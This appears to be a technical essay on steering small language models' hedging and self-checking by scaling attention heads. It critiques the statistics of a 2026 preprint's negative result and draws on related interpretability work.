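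Checking for over-hedging requires separate results for right and wrong answers, which Ji and colleagues report. Their adjusted version of steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's average doubt from 0.49 to 0.61 on wrong answers, and from 0.17 to 0.20 on correct ones. The model's doubt became more informative because the method first estimates how much the model's answers to a question vary in meaning, then adds more of the direction where the wording expresses too little of that uncertainty. The direction itself does not distinguish right from wrong answers. Scaling a head by a constant α involves no such estimate, so any difference between right and wrong answers has to come from the model itself. The share of refusals also rose, from 19.1 to 27.9 per cent, which probably accounts for some of the added doubt.

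Another way to judge doubt is to compare it with the model's internal confidence instead of with correctness. On one such measure, a score of 0.5 means that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current models at about 0.5 to 0.7. However, there is no agreed measure of internal confidence. Gani and colleagues used three and found that they often gave conflicting results for the same text. Assertion asymmetry avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish a model that is unaware of an error from one that is internally unsure and still sounds certain.

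### Keeping the groups fixed

Scaling can change which answers are correct, and this alone can change the asymmetry. Take Gemma's baseline and suppose that scaling a head turns the five correct but hedged answers into wrong ones, and does not change how firmly the model puts any of its 100 answers. Regrouping the answers gives 53 correct ones, all asserted, and 47 wrong ones, of which 38 are asserted:

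$$\frac{38}{47} - \frac{53}{53} = 0.81 - 1 = -0.19$$

The model has only lost knowledge, but its doubt now looks informative. The result would meet the target of −0.15 that *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* set for improving Gemma's asymmetry. Keeping the groups as they were at α = 1 leaves the asymmetry at −0.009, which correctly shows that delivery did not change.

The main analysis should therefore group questions by whether the unmodified model answered them correctly, and keep those groups at every α. Results regrouped by whether the modified model answered correctly are also worth reporting, because they describe the answers its users would receive. A table of how many answers went from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct explains any gap between the two sets of results. If the model samples its answers, a single baseline answer may be right by luck, so generating several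 and excluding questions on which they disagree is better.

Genadi and colleagues took a related precaution. They counted the correct answers a model abandoned when the user objected, and divided by the number of answers that were correct before the objection. This excludes questions the model got wrong at first. However, the steered model also gave the first answers, so the set of questions counted changed somewhat between steering settings. In Gemma 3 4B, steering heads along a learned direction raised first-answer accuracy from 52.4 to 54.8 per cent. This small change is unlikely to matter much here, but steering a head that affected factual recall could cause a larger one.

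### Appropriate hedging is not a test of monotonicity

Some studies score whether hedging is appropriate instead of how often it occurs. In its simplest form, such a score counts the correct answers that the model asserts and the wrong ones that it hedges. This is a reasonable summary of quality, but it can rise and then fall when a head has a perfectly steady effect on hedging. The following sweep starts from Gemma's measured baseline, and the other rows are invented:

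| α | Correct answers hedged (of 58) | Wrong answers hedged (of 42) | Hedge rate | Appropriate answers | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 9% | 57% | −0.01 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 14 | 20% | 66% | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 26 | 38% | 72% | −0.41 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 36 | 66% | 64% | −0.34 |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 90% | 48% | −0.09 |

The hedge rate rises at every step. At first, most of the new hedges fall on wrong answers, so the share of appropriate answers rises too. Later, most of them fall on correct answers, and the share drops below its starting point. Turning the head down has a rank correlation of 1 with the hedge rate but −0.3 with the appropriateness score. Someone who tested only that score would conclude that the head has no consistent effect. Assertion asymmetry has the same limitation, as the last column shows.

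The test for a monotone response should therefore use the hedge rate, or the log-probability of a hedged version of a fixed claim. Assertion asymmetry and appropriateness can then be used to judge whether the change is useful and which α is most useful.

A model judge that scores appropriateness has to decide whether an answer should have been hedged, so its own factual errors affect the delivery score. It may also reward hedging phrases whether or not they fit the question. In an early test for *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, a judge gave a fine-tuned model a gain of 33.9 points for handling uncertainty because it did this. When the original and fine-tuned models were scored with the same instructions, the fine-tuned one did slightly worse, with 12.07 points out of 25 against 12.39.

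The paper's later experiments used a judge that rated the appropriateness of hedging from 1 to 5 and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a success. This cut-off hides an improvement from 1 to 3 but counts one from 3 to 4 in full, so a gradual change can look like a jump or no change. One of the paper's head-scaling curves was non-monotonic on a score of this kind. Without the hedge rate at each scaling factor, we can't tell whether the rate of hedging was erratic or only its appropriateness.

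## Turning down humility and self-checking heads in small models: a negative result

The cooking questions come from *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, a preprint that Hari Sadasivan published in April 2026. In its second experiment, Sadasivan tried to make two small models more humble and more careful by turning down selected attention heads. No run improved the intended behaviour while preserving the content of the answers. This is reasonable evidence that the procedure doesn't work reliably in models of this size. It is weaker evidence about what the heads do, because the paper reports no control heads, scaling factors or sample sizes for these runs, and its method of choosing heads may have picked the wrong ones.

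### The aim and the measurements

Sadasivan uses "disposition" for a tendency that a model shows across many tasks, whatever its accuracy. The study names seven dispositions, and the head experiment covers two of them, humility (hedging when appropriate) and self-checking (questioning its own answer). The experiment's reasoning draws on 2021 work by Geva and colleagues, who found that MLP layers store factual knowledge. If facts are stored in the MLPs and dispositions in the attention heads, scaling the heads should change a disposition without affecting the facts.

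The two models were Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2.3 billion effective parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 800 million. The questions were about French cooking, where most answers can be checked against standard references. The judge, DeepSeek V3.2, rated each answer for factual accuracy, appropriateness of hedging, teaching style, self-verification and completeness, with a pass mark of 4 out of 5. Factual accuracy measured content, while the hedging and self-verification ratings measured humility and self-checking.

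The paper is inconsistent about the content measure for Qwen3.5. One passage mentions HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, but the limitations list says the experiment used only cooking questions. It is unclear which test the Qwen results come from.

### Two ways of ranking the heads

Both rankings compare answers the paper calls correct with answers it calls wrong. These labels probably refer to the judge's rating on the disposition, not to factual accuracy. Sadasivan reports that he could not rank heads for a third disposition, teaching style, because the ratings were saturated, meaning that too many answers got the same result. Saturated ratings would not have prevented the ranking if the groups were based on factual accuracy.

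The first method compares the size of a head's output. For each head, it takes the length of the head output $z_h$ at the last generated token, averages it over each group, and scores the head by the absolute difference:

$$s_h = \Big|\,\overline{\lVert z_h \rVert}_{\text{wrong}} - \overline{\lVert z_h \rVert}_{\text{correct}}\Big|$$

The second method also uses the direction of the head's output vectors. It averages the vectors in each group to get $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\mu_{\text{correct}}$, then projects every output onto the difference, $v = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}$, which gives one number per answer. It ranks heads by Cohen's d, which is the gap between the two groups' average projections divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

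The size score favours heads with large outputs. Suppose one head's output has an average length of 40 on correct answers and 41 on wrong ones, while another's averages 2.0 and 2.5. The first head scores 1 and the second 0.5, although the first changed by only 2.5 per cent and the second by 25 per cent. The score also doesn't account for how much the lengths vary within each group, so a large, noisy head can rank high by chance.

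Another problem is that taking the absolute value mixes heads that are more active on wrong answers with heads that are more active on correct ones. If their activity helps to produce those answers, turning down the first kind should improve the disposition and turning down the second should weaken it, so we can't predict whether turning down both together will raise or lower the score.

Both methods measure the heads at the end of the answer, after the model has chosen every fact and hedge. A head that affected those choices earlier may show no difference there. Sadasivan argues later in the paper that the residual stream at the last token mainly reflects that the model has finished a confident answer. If so, the last token is a poor place to look for heads that control humility.

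### The five variants

Sadasivan then turned down the top-ranked heads by a constant factor. The paper lists five variants:

| Variant | Model | Disposition | Ranking | Disposition score | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma 4 E2B | Humility | Size | Did not move | Fell by 7 points |
| 2 | Gemma 4 E2B | Self-checking | Size | Wrong direction | Flat |
| 3 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Humility | Size | Non-monotone | Fell, then recovered |
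| 4 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Humility, new seed | Size | Wrong direction | Worse |
| 5 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Humility | Direction | No separable axis | Not applicable |

The 7-point drop is the only number the paper gives for these results. It omits the factors, the number of heads, the number of questions and the scores at each factor. According to the paper, all scripts and result files are public, but it lists only those for its third experiment. It also names a different repository from the one that Tinman Lab, Sadasivan's organization, links to on its page, so anyone repeating the runs may need to check both for the missing settings.

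Without a sample size, we can't tell whether the loss of content in variant 1 is more than chance would produce. If the run used 100 questions, ten answers going from right to wrong and three from wrong to right would produce a 7-point drop. An exact test on those 13 changes gives p = 0.09. A larger run could make the same drop convincing, but we would still need matched control heads to show that it came from these heads in particular.

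The steady humility score in variant 1 may partly reflect a lenient judge. In the third experiment, the same judge passed 79 of 100 Gemma answers on hedging. These seem to be the same 100 answers as in Gemma's baseline, where 38 were wrong and confidently stated. If so, at least 17 of those confident errors passed, because only 62 answers were not confident errors. A judge this lenient could give the same score even if the model hedged more or less often.

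Variant 2 may be informative despite its label. Self-checking moved in the wrong direction while content stayed flat, as one would expect if the selected heads affected self-checking and not facts. That is a failure for someone who wants to improve the model, but it may be a positive result for someone who wants to know what a head contributes, provided that the shift is larger than the effect of control heads and recurs on new questions. The paper doesn't give the size of the shift. In the third experiment, 26 of 100 Gemma answers passed on self-verification, a rate with a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so a shift of a few points in a run of that size could easily be noise.

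Variant 3 was the only apparent success. The humility score evidently improved at some scaling factor, but it did not move steadily, and content fell before recovering. Noise would usually produce an irregular curve too. When Sadasivan repeated the run with another random seed, the humility score moved in the wrong direction and content got worse. He does not explain what the seed controlled. If it changed the sampled answers or the choice of questions, the results vary between runs by at least as much as the supposed improvement. That is a good reason to reject the improvement, but it is not evidence that the heads have no effect, because an experiment this noisy would miss a modest one.

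Variant 5 is an analysis of head outputs, not a scaling run, so the scaling evidence comes from four runs, three on humility and one on self-checking.

The results may also have been weak because scaling a few heads was not enough. Sadasivan reports that the differences between the groups were spread across Gemma's heads, whereas in Qwen3.5 they clustered in layer 23. If many heads each contribute a little to humility, turning down a few would barely change it. Obidov and colleagues needed to scale many heads at once to have a large effect on refusals.

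### Parallel means can belong to separate groups

In Qwen3.5, the heads ranked highest by direction had a Cohen's d above 1.3, which would normally count as a strong difference. Sadasivan dismisses this difference because, for every top head, the cosine between the two group means was between 0.96 and 0.998, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. He concludes that the groups are not linearly separable, meaning that no flat boundary can divide them.

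A cosine near 1 doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose the group means are (100, 0) and (100, 1), and the outputs in each group vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The cosine between the means is 0.99995, yet a boundary halfway between them is five standard deviations from each mean, so almost every output would fall on the correct side.

Moving the origin changes the cosine between the means but not how separable the groups are. If we subtract (100, 0.5) from every output in the example, the means become (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), and their cosine is −1, but the two groups are exactly as far apart as before. Separability depends on the distance between the means relative to the variation within the groups, and the cosine leaves out that variation.

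The reported cosines don't even imply that the means were close together. For two means of equal length $L$ with a cosine of $c$, the distance between them is

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{correct}} \rVert = L\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

At a cosine of 0.998 this is 6 per cent of their length, and at 0.96 it is 28 per cent.

Sadasivan attributes the large d to very low variation along the line between the means. But when a gap is large compared with the variation, the groups are separate along that line. Low variation would be misleading only if it were underestimated. If a d of 1.3 were accurate, and the groups were equally large and had normal distributions of equal spread, the best boundary would classify about 74 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

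The cosine still matters for scaling, because it implies that most of the head's output is common to both groups, and multiplying the output by 0.5 halves that common part too. In the example, the means go from (100, 0) and (100, 1) to (50, 0) and (50, 0.5). The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5, while both means lose 50 units of output unrelated to the difference between the groups. That could damage the content with little effect on the disposition.

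Shrinking the outputs towards their overall average of (100, 0.5) would be more precise. At α = 0.5 the group means would be (100, 0.25) and (100, 0.75), which halves the gap and leaves the common part intact. Sweeping α this way would have been a better test of whether the difference between the groups matters.

### An effect size that chance could produce

A more likely explanation for the large effect size is that Sadasivan computed the direction $v$ and the effect size from the same answers. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of answers for scoring. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for researchers, warns that using the same data to define a variable and then to test it distorts the result, an error it calls circular analysis or "double dipping".

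The size of the distortion is easy to estimate. Suppose that a head's output has $D$ independent coordinates, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the two groups don't really differ. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers in the groups, the sample means will still differ slightly in every coordinate, with a variance of $\sigma^2(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$. The direction $v$ points along all of these accidental differences at once, so projecting the answers onto it adds them up. The gap between the groups along $v$ is about $\sigma\sqrt{D(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)}$, while the variation within each group is still about $\sigma$. Dividing one by the other gives the effect size to expect from chance:

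$$d_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{D\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the model, only every fourth of Qwen3.5-0.8B's 24 layers uses ordinary attention, with eight heads whose outputs each have 256 coordinates. The top heads came from layers 11, 19 and 23, which are ordinary attention layers if one counts from zero. $D$ can therefore be as high as 256, but it is lower if the coordinates vary together, as they usually do. The table shows $d_{\text{chance}}$ for the full 256 and for 40:

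| Answers in each group | 40 independent coordinates | 256 independent coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

With 50 answers in each group, a head would reach the reported effect size of 1.3 by chance if its output had the equivalent of only about 42 independent coordinates. Picking the highest-ranked heads raises the effect size expected by chance further. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, so this doesn't prove that the result is due to chance, but an effect size of 1.3 could arise without any real difference between the groups.

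Two simple tests could show whether the top heads' scores reflect a real difference. One is to compute $v$ from half of the answers and the effect size from the other half, where a head with no real difference would have an average effect size of zero. The other is to shuffle the labels many times and repeat the whole ranking each time, which shows how high the top heads score by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also running the same analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social photographs in a dead fish. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the 2025 paper found that internal features of BERT correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, even when the model's weights were random. One could run this check on Qwen3.5 by feeding the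 existing questions and answers to a copy with random weights and keeping the labels. If the top heads still scored above 1.3, the effect size would not be evidence about what the trained heads had learned.

Variant 5 would not show that humility has no separable direction, whatever the results of these tests. If the effect size survived, such a direction would exist, but nobody would yet have tested it by intervention. If the effect disappeared, the original ranking would have been uninformative. Even a real difference would not mean the heads are causal. Jain and colleagues found that the head in Gemma whose attention shifted most under agreeable personas was not causal.

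The paper's other two experiments add to the doubt about signals found in a single set of answers. In the third, Sadasivan trained a linear classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from Gemma's last-layer activations at the final token. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is chance), was 0.683 in cross-validation on 100 answers but 0.516 on 193 fresh prompts. Averaging the last four layers raised it only to 0.557, and a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, reached 0.519. A classifier for appropriate hedging also fell, from 0.599 to 0.515. The fresh prompts were harder, which may explain part of these drops. Gemma's share of correct answers fell from 58 to 28.5 per cent, and SmolLM2's from 56 to 4.7. Sadasivan did not check the head rankings on fresh prompts. In the first experiment, fine-tuned models picked up their teachers' openings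 and hedging phrases, but Gemma's coverage of required facts fell from 0.452 to 0.379 even though the training answers contained the right facts. Fine-tuning changes many weights, so this doesn't show that a few selected heads control style.

### The claim that these heads carry style

Sadasivan nevertheless concludes that attention heads at this scale carry style and not disposition. On his account, turning them down weakens an answer's style and damages the answer without changing what it asserts. But the paper's summary of the experiment lists "Nothing stable" under what moved. The paper reports no measure of style for the scaling runs, so we can't tell from them whether style weakened. The 7-point fall in factual accuracy in variant 1 also counts against his claim, since it suggests that the answers did assert something different.

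To support the claim, a sweep would need to show a steady change in style that control heads don't reproduce, with the facts and the rate of hedging unchanged. The share of answers with a warm opening would be one simple measure. The numbers below are invented:

| α | Warm openings, tested heads scaled | Warm openings, control heads scaled | Required facts stated, tested heads scaled | Hedged answers, tested heads scaled |
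|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 79% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 79% | 44% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 77% | 45% | 9% |
| 0 | 20% | 76% | 44% | 10% |

This would be good evidence that the heads affect an answer's style and not its claims or caution, provided there were enough questions and a second set gave similar results. If warm openings became rarer as the answers lost facts, general damage would be the simpler explanation. The judge already had an axis for teaching style, so ratings of the existing answers on that axis could give a first indication.

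### How far the negative result extends

Sadasivan rejects a narrow claim, that one can shift a disposition while preserving content by ranking heads on their activity in two groups of answers and turning down the highest-ranked ones by a constant factor. He considers this false for humility in both models and for self-checking in Gemma, though the self-checking conclusion rests on one run. The other dispositions were either impossible to rank or left out of the experiment.

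The largest model in the study had about 2.3 billion effective parameters, and he cautions that models of 4 or 7 billion may behave differently. All the ratings came from one judge in one domain. He also leaves open whether the method would work on tasks whose answers can be checked mechanically, such as by running a program or verifying a sum.

He lists several untested places to intervene: the projection that produces the value vectors, the last matrix of the MLPs, and the residual stream. Scaling the value projection by a constant factor would add little beyond scaling the head outputs, and it would be less precise in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where groups of four heads share value vectors. Intervening on the MLPs or the residual stream would differ more from scaling the head outputs.

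### A checkable task where three heads are enough

Self-checking can depend on a few heads when the task is narrow and the model has something definite to check against. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle. For example, the model has to combine 20, 14 and 40 to reach 28. It tries one combination after another and marks each as working or not.

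Because the target number appears in the prompt, the researchers looked for heads that attend to it when the model has just found the right answer. Of 576 heads, 33 put at least 10 per cent of their attention on that number. The researchers ranked these heads by how strongly their weights activate MLP neurons that promote words such as "success", then set their outputs to zero one after another. Removing as few as three heads disabled the check. Switching off the MLP neurons instead made the model less certain, but it still recognized correct solutions.

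Lee and colleagues' experiment had several advantages over the cooking experiment. They chose heads that read the information needed for the check and studied the model just before it gave its verdict, instead of at the end of the answer. The outcome was a single word, so they needed no judge to rate it. In a cooking answer, self-verification can mean many things, and the prompt usually contains no correct answer to compare with.

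They also found other small groups of heads whose removal disables the check, and they describe their three heads as a critical component of the mechanism, not all of it. They removed the heads completely, so we don't know whether the model's checking would become gradually less reliable as α fell from 1 to 0.
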